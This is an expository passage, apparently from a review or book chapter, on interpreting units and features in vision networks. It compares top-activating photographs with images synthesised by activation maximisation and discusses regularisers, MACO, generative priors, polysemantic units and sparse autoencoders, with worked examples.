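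The two findings conflict less than they seem to, since they come from different tests. One test is whether a viewer can see something the top images have in common. The other, Network Dissection, checks whether the strongly activated regions across a whole labelled collection overlap with something people have marked. A random mixture's top few images may well be similar even if it doesn't follow any one concept through the rest of the collection. Bau's team also counted distinct concepts, so the number would fall if many mixtures matched the same few. *Feature Visualization* takes an intermediate position, based on first-hand experience with image networks, that random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than single units.

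It took a measurement over labelled images to show that single units in these networks are special. One unit's sheet of top-activating photographs is weak evidence on its own. It would be useful to compare it with sheets for random directions in the same layer, made from the same collection of images. If many of those also show faces, the faces on the unit's sheet reflect the collection more than the unit.

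### Looking below the top

The photographs that most activate a unit show only a tiny part of what it does. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) switched off each channel of a ResNet-50 in turn and recorded how much the network's accuracy and error changed on each of 50,000 images. On average, the 15 images that most activated a channel accounted for 0.26 per cent of its total effect. The top tenth of the images accounted for 31 per cent, and the top half for 77 per cent.

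| Images, ranked by activation | Share of the images | Share of the channel's effect |
|---|---|---|
| Top 15 | 0.03% | 0.26% |
| Top 100 | 0.2% | 1.5% |
| Top 1,000 | 2% | 10.2% |
| Top 5,000 | 10% | 31.4% |
| Top 25,000 | 50% | 77.5% |

Per image, the top 15 matter almost nine times as much as the average, so it is reasonable for researchers to start with them. The measure also adds up both helpful and harmful changes, so thousands of tiny disturbances count towards the total. But the lower activations can differ in kind as well as in strength. One channel responded most strongly to snow and skiing, and at lower levels to dog-like animals, which its top photographs would not have shown.

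To see what the top photographs leave out, researchers can divide the range of activations into bands and show a random sample from each. For the imaginary face unit and the 2012 mix of images, about 95 per cent of the photographs with an activation near 3 would be faces, about 80 per cent near 2, and half near the threshold of 1.21. The reader would see how the share of faces falls with activation, and what the other photographs show. A random sample of photographs labelled as faces would also show which faces the unit misses.

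Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, apply this thinking to written descriptions of neurons. Earlier studies asked people whether a description fitted the top images. This doesn't show whether it fits images with lower activations, or whether other images that match the description activate the neuron. The 2025 team instead estimated the correlation, across the whole collection, between a neuron's activation and the presence of the described concept. Paying people to check every image would have cost about $600 per description, and a small random sample may contain no examples because most concepts are rare. The team therefore sampled images with a high activation and a high estimated chance of containing the concept more often, then gave them less weight in the calculation to correct for this. This cut the number of images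 needed by a factor of about 30.

They compared five automatic methods on 200 neurons. The best, which fits its descriptions to the whole range of activations, reached an average correlation of 0.19, and the other four reached between 0.12 and 0.16. They think a focus on the top images partly explains the lower scores, because it makes descriptions too specific. Even the best score is low, and a correlation still depends on the collection of images. The imaginary face unit's activation would correlate at 0.63 with the presence of a face in the 2012 mix, but at only 0.05 in the collection with 37 faces.

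A random sample of images is not a substitute for the top-activating ones. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) compared descriptions based on five of a neuron's top 20 samples with descriptions based on five random samples from a collection of 23,000. For neurons that respond to images, descriptions based on the top samples predicted the neuron's activations slightly better (a score of 0.160 against 0.140). The comparison favoured the top samples, because the activations to be predicted also came from the top 20. Still, five random images will usually include nothing that the neuron responds to strongly.

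Showing low-activation images alongside the top ones seems to work better than showing either alone. Gu and colleagues gave an AI model examples for a feature and asked which of two new photographs would activate it more. They chose pairs that the network represented as similar overall but that differed sharply in this feature. On a collection of bird photographs, the model was right 66.3 per cent of the time with top images only and 73.0 per cent with low-activation images as well, where guessing would give 50. Accuracy rose in all eight combinations of network and image collection, by 1.7 to 6.9 points. The gains were smallest on ImageNet, which has a broad mix of objects, and larger on the collections of birds and cars, where the top images share more details that are irrelevant to the feature.

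## How is an image synthesised for a unit?

Searching for an image that activates a unit as strongly as possible is usually called activation maximisation. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) credits Dumitru Erhan, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues with introducing the method in 2009.

### The search, step by step

The network's weights stay fixed throughout, and the program works as follows:

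1. It fills an image x with random pixel values.
2. It runs the image through the network and records the unit's activation, a(x).
3. It backpropagates from the unit to the pixels to get the gradient, ∂a/∂x.
4. It adds a small multiple of the gradient to the image, which moves each pixel in the direction that raises the activation.
5. It applies a regulariser, for example a slight blur, to keep the image from filling with noise.
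6. It goes back to step 2, and stops when the activation is high enough or after a fixed number of rounds.

Most of the images in *Feature Visualization* took 2,560 rounds. In mathematical terms, the program looks for

x* = arg max ( a(x) − R(x) )

where R(x) is a penalty that is larger for less natural images. In practice, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, replaced the penalty with an operation r that makes the image slightly more regular after every step:

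x ← r( x + η ∂a/∂x )

Here η is the step size. Operations are more flexible than penalties because some useful operations, such as setting the faintest pixels to zero, don't correspond to following the gradient of any penalty.

The image also depends on what a(x) measures. If the target is a whole channel, a(x) is usually the sum or average over all positions, so the program can raise it by repeating the same pattern across the image. A picture with six eyes may therefore come from a channel that responds to one eye at a time.

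The formula also leaves out every other unit. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of the output unit for the hartebeest, an African antelope. An image that maximises that unit's activation is likely to activate the impala unit too, perhaps more strongly, because the two animals look alike. A synthesised face is therefore no evidence that a unit responds to faces more than other units do. The program can instead maximise the unit's share of the activation in its layer, and the image then shows more of what distinguishes the unit from the others.

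### Two units small enough to work by hand

Take an "image" of three pixels and a linear unit with weights (3, 4, 0), so that a = 3x₁ + 4x₂. The third pixel has no effect. As in the 2012 experiment, the squares of the pixel values must add up to 1, which means that the image has length 1. The gradient is (3, 4, 0) everywhere. With a step size of 0.1, and rescaling to length 1 after each step, the search goes like this:

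| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 1.80 |
| After 1 step | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.63 | 3.39 |
| After 2 steps | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 4.24 |
| After 3 steps | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.31 | 4.65 |
| In the limit | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 5.00 |

The best image is (0.6, 0.8, 0), which is the list of weights shrunk to length 1. Suppose the top photograph in some collection is (0.6, 0.7, 0.39). Its activation is 4.6, almost as high, but it also has a clearly visible third pixel that does not affect the unit. Someone who saw only the photograph could easily think that the third pixel mattered. The synthesised image is the better guide here because it shows only what activates the unit.

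The third pixel's gradient is zero, so it fades only because of the rescaling. Without a limit on length, it would stay at 0.80 while the other two grew, and the image would contain a leftover of the random start that looks like a preference of the unit. A penalty can replace the limit. With R(x) = 2.5(x₁² + x₂² + x₃²), the search ends at the same image, (0.6, 0.8, 0).

A pooling unit, like those in the 2012 network, can have the activation a = √(x₁² + x₂²). Among images of length 1, all those with x₃ = 0 give the maximum activation of 1, including (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6, 0). The gradient always points in the direction of (x₁, x₂, 0), so the search keeps the starting ratio of x₁ to x₂. A search from (0.6, 0, 0.8) ends at (1, 0, 0), and one from (0, 0.6, 0.8) ends at (0, 1, 0).

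If x₁ and x₂ stand for the same edge in two slightly different places, the synthesised image shows the edge in only one place, though the unit responds equally to both. A single image therefore doesn't show which changes leave the unit's response the same. To find out more, Yosinski and colleagues ran the search several times from different random images and treated the variation in the results as information about the unit. This doesn't always help. Nguyen and colleagues report that in large networks, different starting images often lead to similar results.

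### Why an unrestricted search produces noise

Without a regulariser, the search usually fills the image with fine speckle and stripes. Nguyen and colleagues show such an image for the bell pepper output unit. It activates the unit strongly, and the network classifies it as a bell pepper, but a person would see only noise.

The number of pixels is part of the explanation. An image of 227 by 227 pixels in three colours has 154,587 values. If a linear unit's weights are all 0.01 or −0.01, raising every value with a positive weight by 0.01 and lowering every other value by 0.01 increases the activation by 154,587 × 0.01 × 0.01, or about 15.5. If the direction of each 0.01 change is chosen at random instead, the activation typically changes by only about 0.04. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, both changes to the image would be almost invisible. Near any one image, a deep network behaves roughly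 like a linear unit, so following its gradient can add up thousands of tiny effects unrelated to recognisable objects.

Starting the same calculation from a photograph produces an adversarial example, an image that looks unchanged to a person but that the network classifies as something else. In one well-known case, a network classified a slightly altered photograph of a school bus as an ostrich.

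*Feature Visualization* attributes the noise's fine grain, which the number of pixels doesn't explain, partly to layers that skip positions. When a filter moves two pixels at a time, it can cover some pixels more often than others. Backpropagation then adds up more terms for the pixels covered more often, which leaves a checkerboard pattern in the gradient.

Yosinski and colleagues offer another hypothesis. Photographs contain much more broad variation in light than fine detail. In the first layer of the networks they measured, the five filters for the broadest patterns had an average activation of 90, and the five for the finest patterns had 5.4. A second-layer unit may therefore need larger weights on the fine filters to use both kinds of information. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by those same weights, which would exaggerate its fine detail. They call this explanation tentative,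 and *Feature Visualization* says the causes are not fully understood.

The noise is a correct result of the search for the input that activates the unit most, and it shows that the unit responds strongly to things no camera would record. But it doesn't help a researcher who wants to know how the unit behaves on photographs. The amount of noise also varies between networks. The 2012 image was constrained only by a fixed norm and still looked like a face, and Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) note in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* that networks trained to resist adversarial examples produce less noise.

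### Decay, blur and clipping

The simplest regularisers work directly on the pixels, and Yosinski and colleagues combined four of them.

Decay multiplies the whole image by a number slightly below 1 at each step, which keeps a few extreme pixels from dominating. Like the limit on length, it also fades any pixel that the gradient doesn't keep reinforcing.

Blurring removes fine detail, and the team did it every fourth step to save time. A related penalty, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Both methods also weaken real edges, so the image synthesised for a unit that responds to sharp edges may be misleadingly soft.

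The other two operations set unimportant pixels to zero, which displays as the average colour of the training images. The first removes the faintest pixels, and the second removes those that contribute least to the activation, estimated by multiplying each pixel's value by its gradient. In the starting image (0.6, 0, 0.8) from the linear example, the third pixel is the brightest, so the first operation would keep it. The second would remove it, because its gradient is 0 and its contribution is therefore 0.8 × 0 = 0.

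How strongly should each operation act? The team tried 300 random combinations of settings, looked at the resulting images, and chose four combinations that complemented each other:

| Decay per step | Blur width (pixels) | Faintest pixels removed | Least-contributing pixels removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 50% | none |
| 30% | no blur | 20% | none |
| 0.01% | 1.0 | none | none |
| none | 0.5 | none | 90% |

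They considered the third combination the best and used it for most of their published images. Since they chose the settings to produce recognisable pictures, getting recognisable pictures is weak evidence that the units respond to recognisable things. Differences between the pictures are better evidence, because none of these operations favours faces over wheels. If one unit yields a face and another a wheel under the same settings, the difference must come from the network, apart from some effect of the random start.

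### Random shifts and Fourier waves

Another remedy is to shift, rotate or resize the image slightly at random before each step. The program then searches for an image that activates the unit strongly on average across all these versions. This suppresses fine noise, which raises the activation only when it lines up exactly with the unit's weights. If a pattern of one-pixel stripes matches the weights perfectly, moving it by one pixel swaps the light and dark stripes and turns the highest activation into the lowest. But a wave 64 pixels wide keeps 99.5 per cent of its effect after the same shift.

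The procedure in *Feature Visualization* pads the image by 16 pixels, shifts it by up to 16 pixels, scales it by up to 5 per cent, rotates it by up to 5 degrees, shifts it again by up to 8 pixels, and crops the padding. A face is still recognisable after these changes, as most other things a person could identify would be.

The article combines these shifts with a different way of storing the image. A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves, from broad bands of light and dark to stripes one pixel wide. Each wave has a strength, called its magnitude, and a phase, which determines where its light and dark parts fall. The program scales each wave to its typical strength in photographs, then adjusts the waves instead of the pixels.

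Without the scaling, plain gradient steps on the waves would produce exactly the same images as plain steps on the pixels. The scaling makes broad waves grow faster. Suppose a broad wave is typically ten times as strong as a fine one, and the activation is equally sensitive to both. With plain gradient steps, the broad wave then grows 100 times as fast, because the scaling multiplies its gradient by ten and multiplies the resulting change by ten again when the program turns the waves back into an image.

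This method slows the appearance of fine detail but does not prevent it. In principle, the best image is the same as before, and only the search for it changes. The article leaves open whether the method just speeds up the search or leads it to a different local optimum. The method also adds a little information about photographs, because the program uses the correlations between colours in the training images.

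### Image generators and the problem of the prior

All these remedies rest on a prior, an assumption about what natural images look like. The most powerful priors are themselves neural networks trained on photographs. Nguyen and colleagues describe a method from 2016 that uses a generator, a network that turns a list of 4,096 numbers, the code, into an image. They trained it to reconstruct ImageNet photographs from the activations of another network. To synthesise an image for a unit, the program searches for the best code h instead of the best pixels:

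h* = arg max ( a(G(h)) − R(h) )

Here G(h) is the image that the generator produces from the code h. Backpropagation runs from the unit through the image and the generator to the code. A small change in the code alters many pixels together, so the result has natural colours and a coherent shape. Images made by optimising the pixels directly often show scattered pieces of an object.

The linear example shows the drawback. Suppose that the third pixel always equals the first in photographs, as hair usually accompanies a face, and that the generator has learned this rule. It can only produce images with x₃ = x₁. Among those of length 1, the best is about (0.33, 0.88, 0.33), with an activation of 4.5. The third pixel is nonzero again, although it doesn't affect the activation. The synthesised image has the same weakness as the photograph, because a viewer can't tell from the picture alone which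 parts the unit requires and which the generator added.

A stronger prior makes the image easier to read, but it also makes it harder to tell whether a face in the image came from the unit or from the prior, as with the generator-made faces from the untrained networks of 2021. An image made with a weak prior may be unreadable, though any structure in it must come mostly from the network.

However, the network being studied can override a learned prior in some respects. Nguyen and colleagues trained a network on photographs with swapped colour channels, and the generator still produced images in the swapped colours, although it had learned from normal photographs. The generator could also make blurry and cut-up images. In another test, they searched for an image that would make a captioning network output "A bird is sitting on a branch". They got branches without birds, which pointed to a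 real fault in the captioning network. When they edited the bird out of a photograph, the network still described one. These tests don't show that every detail in a given image comes from the network.

A researcher can check a detail by removing it from the synthesised image and measuring the activation again. In the linear example, setting the third pixel to zero would leave the activation at 4.5, showing that the pixel's original value came from the generator.

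### Fixed magnitudes and vision transformers

Fel and colleagues wanted natural-looking images from newer networks without a learned generator. They used the Fourier method to synthesise images for the output units of a vision transformer. Even with many random transformations, the images contained far more fine detail than photographs do. They had not seen this excess detail in older convolutional networks.

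Their solution, magnitude-constrained optimisation (MACO), fixes the magnitude of every wave at its average over a large set of photographs and searches only over the phases:

φ* = arg max a( F⁻¹( r·e^(iφ) ) )

Here r holds the fixed magnitudes, φ holds the phases, and F⁻¹ turns the waves back into an image. The program can shift the waves but can't make the fine ones stronger. It can still form a wide range of shapes, because people recognise objects mainly from the phases. The only random transformations are cropping and a little added noise.

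To test the method, the team gave the images to six other networks. These networks classified 64 to 96 per cent of the images made from FlexiViT, a vision transformer, as the intended class, compared with 25 to 61 per cent for the Fourier method. The team also removed parts of each method and measured how far the resulting images were from real photographs of the class and how strongly they activated the output unit.

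| Images for FlexiViT output units | Distance from photographs | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| MACO with crops and noise | 208 | 5.1 |
| MACO without crops | 299 | 8.2 |
| MACO without crops or noise | 325 | 11.7 |
| Fourier method with transformations | 259 | 3.2 |
| Fourier method without transformations | 313 | 12.4 |

Within each method, the less natural images activate the unit more strongly. Taken literally, activation maximisation therefore makes the least regularised image in the table the best one, and MACO is designed to trade some activation for a more natural look. This trade-off does not always hold between methods, since full MACO beats the full Fourier method on both measures.

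*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) repeats the claim that MACO needs no parametric model of images. MACO uses no generator, but its magnitudes still come from photographs, and this restricts the images it can produce. Every wave must appear at full strength, whether or not the unit responds to it, so the areas that don't matter to the unit still get filled with something. A mask can fade out the regions where the gradient was small during the search. Fel and colleagues also concede that a realistic image isn't necessarily a good explanation, and that revealing some features may require magnitudes that differ from those of photographs.

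Later work has confirmed that vision transformers are difficult but hasn't settled why. In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) applied one Fourier-based procedure to three convolutional networks and a vision transformer. The images for the transformer's output units were more abstract and diffuse. Zhu and Cangelosi attribute this to the way the transformer combines information from the whole image. However, they judged the images by eye, and their algorithm as printed doesn't scale the waves, so it may do little to restrain fine detail. Given the results with MACO, some of the difference could come from the regulariser and not from what the transformer's units respond to.

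The choice of unit may matter as much as the regulariser. In *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) used MACO to illustrate why a network classified a photograph as it did. For each of 1,000 photographs, they picked the six units that contributed most to the network's answer and synthesised one image to maximise the sum of those units' activations. They checked whether the network gave the synthesised image the same label as the photograph.

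It did so 92 per cent of the time for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, but only 11 per cent of the time for a vision transformer. Replacing units with directions found by a sparse autoencoder raised the transformer's score to 99 per cent and lowered ResNet-50's to 83 per cent. The regulariser was the same each time, so the low score for the transformer's own units can't be due to MACO alone. A likely reason is that the information behind a label is spread over many more than six units. The test concerns groups of units and labels, so it doesn't show how accurate a picture of any single unit is. It does suggest that a search for face neurons in a transformer should include directions as well as individual units.

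### Diffusion models

The newest and strongest priors are diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture through many small corrections, usually guided by a text prompt. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) applies activation maximisation to features inside such a model by adjusting the compressed code from which the model produces an image. The search starts from an image that the model generated while the researchers steered it with the feature, rather than from noise, so that first image probably influences how the result looks.

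*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) uses a diffusion model to study a separate image classifier, and searches for words instead of pixels or codes. A language model fills the blanks in a short prompt, Stable Diffusion draws the picture, and the classifier processes it. Backpropagation then runs back to a small set of numbers that influence which words the language model chooses. The target can be an output unit or a unit in an earlier layer.

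Their comparison with simpler prompts shows how much such a prior can contribute. For 30 ImageNet classes, they generated 100 pictures per class and counted how many activated the intended class. In 15 of the classes, the classifier relied on features of the object itself, and the optimised prompts succeeded for 88 pictures in 100, compared with 86 for prompts that used the class name alone, without any search. In the other 15, the classifier relied on incidental features, such as the background, and the search helped more, with 63 successes compared with 43.

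The team also checked for bias by starting the search from a wrong word, such as "lion" for the tiger class. The search still found features of the right class, so the starting word doesn't determine the result. This check can't be used to tell which details of the picture Stable Diffusion added by itself.

For a face neuron, the comparison with a plain prompt is essential because Stable Diffusion can draw a convincing face from the word "face" without access to the network under study. If pictures from the plain prompt activate the neuron as strongly as the optimised ones, the measured activation is informative, but the realistic eyes, skin and hair are not evidence about the neuron.

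## What follows when the photographs and the synthesised image agree or disagree?

Researchers show both the photographs and the synthesised image because each can make up for a weakness in the other. The photographs are real inputs, but much of what they contain has no effect on the unit. *Feature Visualization* argues that a synthesised image leaves out this irrelevant content, because optimisation "separates the things causing behavior from things that merely correlate with the causes".

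### Faces or snouts?

Almost every photograph of an animal's face includes a snout, so the top photographs for a unit that responds only to snouts will mostly show faces. The search for a synthesised image instead follows the unit's gradient, which doesn't favour adding eyes and ears around the snout if they don't affect the unit.

The article illustrates this with four pairs of pictures from mixed4a, a middle layer of GoogLeNet, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. Koop (2021) reproduces the captions, all questions, in the lecture slides *eXplainable Artificial Intelligence*. The caption for unit 240 is "Animal faces—or snouts?", and the choices in the other three are baseballs or stripes, clouds or fluffiness, and buildings or sky. In each case, the photographs suggest the first answer and the synthesised image the second.

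The question marks are justified because a search ends at one image, even if the unit responds just as strongly to a different one, as the pooling unit in the worked example did. Unit 240 might also respond to a pair of eyes with no snout. To find out, a researcher could cover the snout in the photographs, then cover everything except the snout, and compare the activations, much as Desimone's team removed parts of faces when testing cells in monkeys. The article does not report such a test.

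"Cause" here means anything that raises the unit's activation, which can include things that only accompany the object. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) gives an example with the output unit for fishing reels. A search that started from a photograph of a fish on grass added more fish instead of a reel. Fish often appear in photographs of reels, and the network had apparently learned to use fish as evidence of a reel. Similarly, if a face neuron has learned to respond to hair, a correct synthesised image will contain hair.

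The argument also depends on the regulariser. *Feature Visualization* places the methods on a scale from no regularisation, through blurring and random shifts, to learned priors. Ranking photographs is at the far end because it allows only images that already exist. Stronger regularisation makes pictures more realistic but raises the risk of misleading correlations, as with the image generators described earlier. The photographs and the synthesised image can then agree because they contain the same correlation, so agreement is most informative when the synthesised image was made with a weak prior, as the 2012 image was.

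### What agreement rules out

If the top photographs show faces and so does an image synthesised from noise with a weak prior, the most likely explanation is that the unit responds strongly to a feature of faces that looks like a face when synthesised. The photograph collection can't be the only reason for the faces, because the synthesis didn't use it, and a quirk of the synthesis can't be the only reason either, because the synthesis played no part in ranking the photographs.

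Agreement between the photographs and the synthesised image leaves much unresolved, because both show only what activates the unit most strongly. A unit with a weak or unstable preference, like the face-selective units reported in untrained networks in 2021, can still produce a matching pair.

A person also has to name what the photographs and the synthesised image show. Someone who has just looked at a sheet of faces is more likely to see a face in a blurry synthesised image. One remedy is to have one person describe the photographs and another describe the synthesised image, without either seeing what the other was shown. Even then, "face", "head" and "two dark spots above a third" may all fit both.

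Disagreement is often more useful because it suggests what to test next. It usually has more than one possible explanation, though:

| Top photographs | Synthesised image | Possible explanations | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | One part, such as a snout | The unit needs only that part, or the search found one of several preferred inputs | Cover the part in the photographs |
| Faces | Faces and something else | The unit has a second preferred input, or the search produced an artefact | Measure activations for photographs of the other thing |
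| Few or no faces | A face | The collection has few faces, or the prior supplied the face | Add photographs of faces, and repeat the search with a weaker prior |
| Several unrelated things | A mixture | The unit responds to each of them, or to a property they share | Synthesise an image for each group of photographs |

### Two channels in front of a webcam

Yosinski and colleagues built a program that displays a network's activations live while the user moves things in front of a webcam. Their network was a close copy of AlexNet, trained on ImageNet. Its last convolutional layer, conv5, has 256 channels, each with activations at 13 by 13 positions. For any channel the user selects, the program also shows nine synthesised images and the nine patches of training images that activate the channel most.

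The nine top patches for channel 151 are all human faces, but in live use the channel also responded to a cat's face and to the faces in a photograph of lions. Yosinski and colleagues describe it as robust to changes in scale, pose, lighting and context. None of the network's 1,000 classes is "face", though many of the training photographs contain faces. The team suggests that the network learned to detect faces because they are useful partial information for recognising other things. The team relied on watching the channel respond and did not report how often it responds to things without a face.

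All nine photographs could show human faces even if the channel also responds to cats. Suppose, as an invented example, that a collection contains 100,000 human faces, 100,000 cat faces and about a million other images. The channel's activations for each group form a bell curve of the same width, with averages 3 standard deviations above the other images for human faces and 2 for cat faces. On average, 8.9 of the top nine photographs would be human faces. Yet a randomly chosen cat face would activate the channel more than a randomly chosen human face about a quarter of the time. The label "human face detector" would therefore fit the top photographs perfectly but describe the channel poorly.

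The photographs and synthesised images disagree for channel 2. Its nine top photographs show dog faces, but in the live test it also responded to flowers printed on a blanket. The synthesised images partly show this response to flowers, while the photographs don't show it at all. This is probably the paper's best example of synthesised images adding information. However, Yosinski and colleagues point out the flowers in these images while discussing the blanket, and it's much easier to recognise a flower in an ambiguous picture once you know to look for one. They also don't establish whether the channel responds to dogs and flowers separately or to a pattern common to both.

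### From dog heads to fur

*Feature Visualization* uses each kind of picture to correct conclusions drawn from the other, over several steps. The first synthesised image for unit 143 of mixed4a contains two eyes and edges that curve only downwards, so it looks like the top of a dog's head. The team then synthesised several images at once, with a term in the formula that rewards differences between them. Some had no eyes, and one had edges that curved upwards. So neither the eyes nor the shape of the head seemed necessary, but the images still shared a fur-like texture.

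Photographs can test this new label. If the unit responds to texture, its top photographs should include things that look like fur but aren't part of a dog's head, such as the spoon mentioned earlier. A single spoon would be easy to dismiss as an accident if it came first, but it is more convincing here because the varied syntheses had already suggested texture. A researcher could test a supposed face neuron the same way, by looking for synthesised images without eyes and then for photographs of things other than faces that match them.

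### Recovering several facets

A facet is one of several different-looking kinds of input that activate the same unit. Human and lion faces are two facets of channel 151. An ordinary search tends to show only one facet or mix fragments of several. There are two main ways to recover more facets.

One is the diversity term used for unit 143. To compare images, the program runs each one through the network and records which channels in a layer are active together:

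Gᵢⱼ = Σ aᵢ(x, y) · aⱼ(x, y), summed over all positions (x, y)

Here aᵢ(x, y) is the activation of channel i at position (x, y). The table of all these sums, called a Gram matrix, describes an image's texture or style. The program turns each image's table into a list of numbers and computes the cosine of the angle between each pair of lists. The cosine is 1 if the two lists are proportional. The program then searches for a set of images with high activations and low cosines.

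In an example with two channels and two positions, the first image has channel 1 active at the left position and channel 2 active at the right, so G₁₁ = G₂₂ = 1 and G₁₂ = G₂₁ = 0. A second image with the positions swapped has the same table, so the cosine is 1 and the program treats the two images as identical. In a third image, both channels are active at the left position, so all four entries are 1 and the cosine with the first image is 2/(√2 × 2), or about 0.71. The term therefore rewards new combinations of patterns but not moving the same pattern elsewhere.

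This method showed that one unit in a later layer, mixed5a, responds to several types of ball. But pushing the images to differ can also add features that aren't needed to activate the unit. The article's example is eyes, which is a problem for anyone studying faces. The method also may not divide the facets as a person would, for example into footballs, golf balls and tennis balls. It would help to publish the activation for each image, and to measure it again with the eyes removed.

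The other method, from Nguyen and colleagues, uses photographs to choose where the search starts. For an output unit, they grouped the roughly 1,300 training photographs of its class into ten clusters according to the activations in one of the network's last layers. They then averaged the 15 photographs closest to the centre of each cluster and started a separate search from each blurry average. For a unit in an earlier layer, they used the 1,000 images out of 50,000 that activated it most.

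The images for the bell pepper output unit showed single red peppers, groups of peppers, and green peppers on the plant, and those for "movie theater" showed rows of seats and the outside of the building. Facets in the first two layers hardly differed. From the third layer on they differed increasingly, first in rotation, pose and colour and later in the kind of object. The team picked the published examples from each layer by hand, so this trend is only an impression.

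Each search starts from photographs, so a match between the resulting image and those photographs is partly due to the starting point. But the starting point doesn't fully determine the result. For one unit, searches that started from a white photocopier and from a truck both ended at something like a yellow dog. A search that started from a stuffed pepper ended at a whole one. Nguyen and colleagues offer three explanations: the two kinds of pepper share many details, the network may never have learned to associate the stuffing with peppers, or whole peppers may be so common that the search tends to end at them. If a facet is missing from the synthesised images, that is therefore only weak evidence that the unit doesn't respond to it.

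The researcher also chooses how many facets to show. Ten clusters produce ten pictures, whether the unit has two facets or fifty. *Feature Visualization* lists getting a complete view of a unit's facets as an unsolved problem.

### Units that respond to unrelated things

Unit 55 of mixed4e, a layer of GoogLeNet, is harder to summarise than a unit that responds to different kinds of ball. With the diversity term, its synthesised images show cats, foxes and cars. Researchers call such a unit polysemantic because it responds strongly to several unrelated kinds of input. The *Feature Visualization* appendix reports that these units begin to appear one layer earlier, in mixed4d, and recommends checking both varied syntheses and photographs. A single synthesised image of unit 55 might show only an animal's face, and a researcher could easily add the unit to a list of face neurons.

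It isn't always clear whether the inputs that activate a unit are related. The synthesised image for one unit studied by Nguyen and colleagues looked like a cross between a turtle and a scuba diver. The unit's top 15 photographs included turtles, divers, whales and sharks, so they suggested the label "something underwater". The mixed image could mean that the unit combines these things, or only that the clusters of photographs were impure, so each search for an image started from a blend. Two methods for tracing the activation back to the pixels didn't settle the question.

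One explanation for mixed units is the superposition hypothesis, which *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) summarises. It holds that a network needs to represent more things than it has units. A layer with n units can have only n directions at exact right angles to one another, but vastly more that are almost at right angles. If each direction stands for something different and few of those things occur in the same image, the network can represent them all with little confusion between them. Each unit then contributes to many directions and responds to many things.

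Here is a small example of how a direction can separate what a unit mixes. Say one unit has an activation of 1 for both a face and a car, while a second has 0.8 for the face and 0.2 for the car. Neither responds to the face alone. But the combination

(5 × second unit − first unit) / 3

is 1 for the face and 0 for the car. The difficulty is finding the right combination among hundreds or thousands of units.

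Labels can help if the researcher already knows what to look for. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained classifiers on a ResNet-50's activations to find directions for 148 kinds of object, using 50 photographs with the object and 50 without it for each kind. The classifiers were right on 81 per cent of new photographs, where guessing would give 50. For each object, the team then collected photographs that the classifier had wrongly accepted and trained a second classifier to detect those. The second classifier was trained without any examples of the object, but it still recognised the object in 74 per cent of cases. Its direction was also similar to the original, with an average cosine of 0.62.

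Much of the first classifier's success therefore seems to have come from things that appear alongside the object. A direction trained on photographs labelled "face" could likewise depend partly on hair or shoulders. The researchers add that people seldom question such directions, because they chose the name in advance.

### Directions from sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder finds directions without labels. The 2012 network was itself a sparse autoencoder, trained to reconstruct images. The newer kind reconstructs the activations of a separate network that has already finished training. Let h be the list of activations in one layer. In its usual form, the autoencoder computes

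z = max(0, Wₑ(h − b)), ĥ = W_d z + c

and training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σⱼ |zⱼ|

Each number zⱼ is the activation of one feature. The matrix Wₑ holds the weights that compute the features from the layer, and the matrix W_d rebuilds the layer from them. The lists b and c are constants that training also adjusts. There are more features than units, but the second term keeps most features at or near zero for any one image. The autoencoder therefore has to represent each image with a few features, which works best if each feature stands for something that recurs often. This encourages features with one meaning but does not guarantee them.

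Both kinds of picture work for features much as they do for units. A program can rank photographs by zⱼ, or it can backpropagate from zⱼ through the autoencoder and the network to the pixels. The same problems of interpretation arise, and a person still has to name the features.

*SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) shows a photograph and a synthesised image for a feature in ResNet-18, a small convolutional network. The synthesised image develops from noise into round shapes and then into objects with the dimpled surface of a golf ball. A heatmap on a photograph of a golf ball highlights the ball, and other features respond to its surface and to parts of the club. Another feature's top photographs include both churches and petrol pumps. Flovik calls this feature "Tower" because the pumps are old and column-shaped. We can't tell from the photographs whether the feature responds to a tower shape in both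 or is polysemantic and "tower" is just a good description of both.

### Face features in current networks

*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) shows both photographs and synthesised images for a single set of features shared by DinoV2, SigLIP and a standard vision transformer. In each training step, the program encodes activations from one network, chosen at random, and uses the result to reconstruct the activations of all three. It keeps only the strongest features for each input, which replaces the penalty in the formula above. The team then synthesised a separate image for each network using MACO, the method with fixed wave magnitudes.

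One of the shared features is "the faces of crowds". Similar pictures from three networks are better evidence than a picture from one, but the agreement isn't fully independent, because the training method forces the networks to share features and they also share a regulariser. An image full of faces also doesn't prove that the feature needs a crowd, since a feature that responds to one face at a time could produce the same image by repeating the face. Photographs can show whether it does if they include portraits of one person as well as crowds.

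Han and colleagues found features in CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, that they labelled "Human Face" and "Frown Face". Both are most active at patches that show what their labels describe. For other features, they also mapped the patches that caused the activation, and this sometimes changed the interpretation. One feature, "roaring face", needs eyes and a nose as well as an open mouth. They traced the "Despair" feature to spilled pills, but it is active only if the picture also shows a frowning face. A researcher who saw only the frowning faces might have labelled it a face feature. Such a map has the advantage of explaining the activation for a real photograph, while a synthesised image can include things that no photograph in the collection contains.

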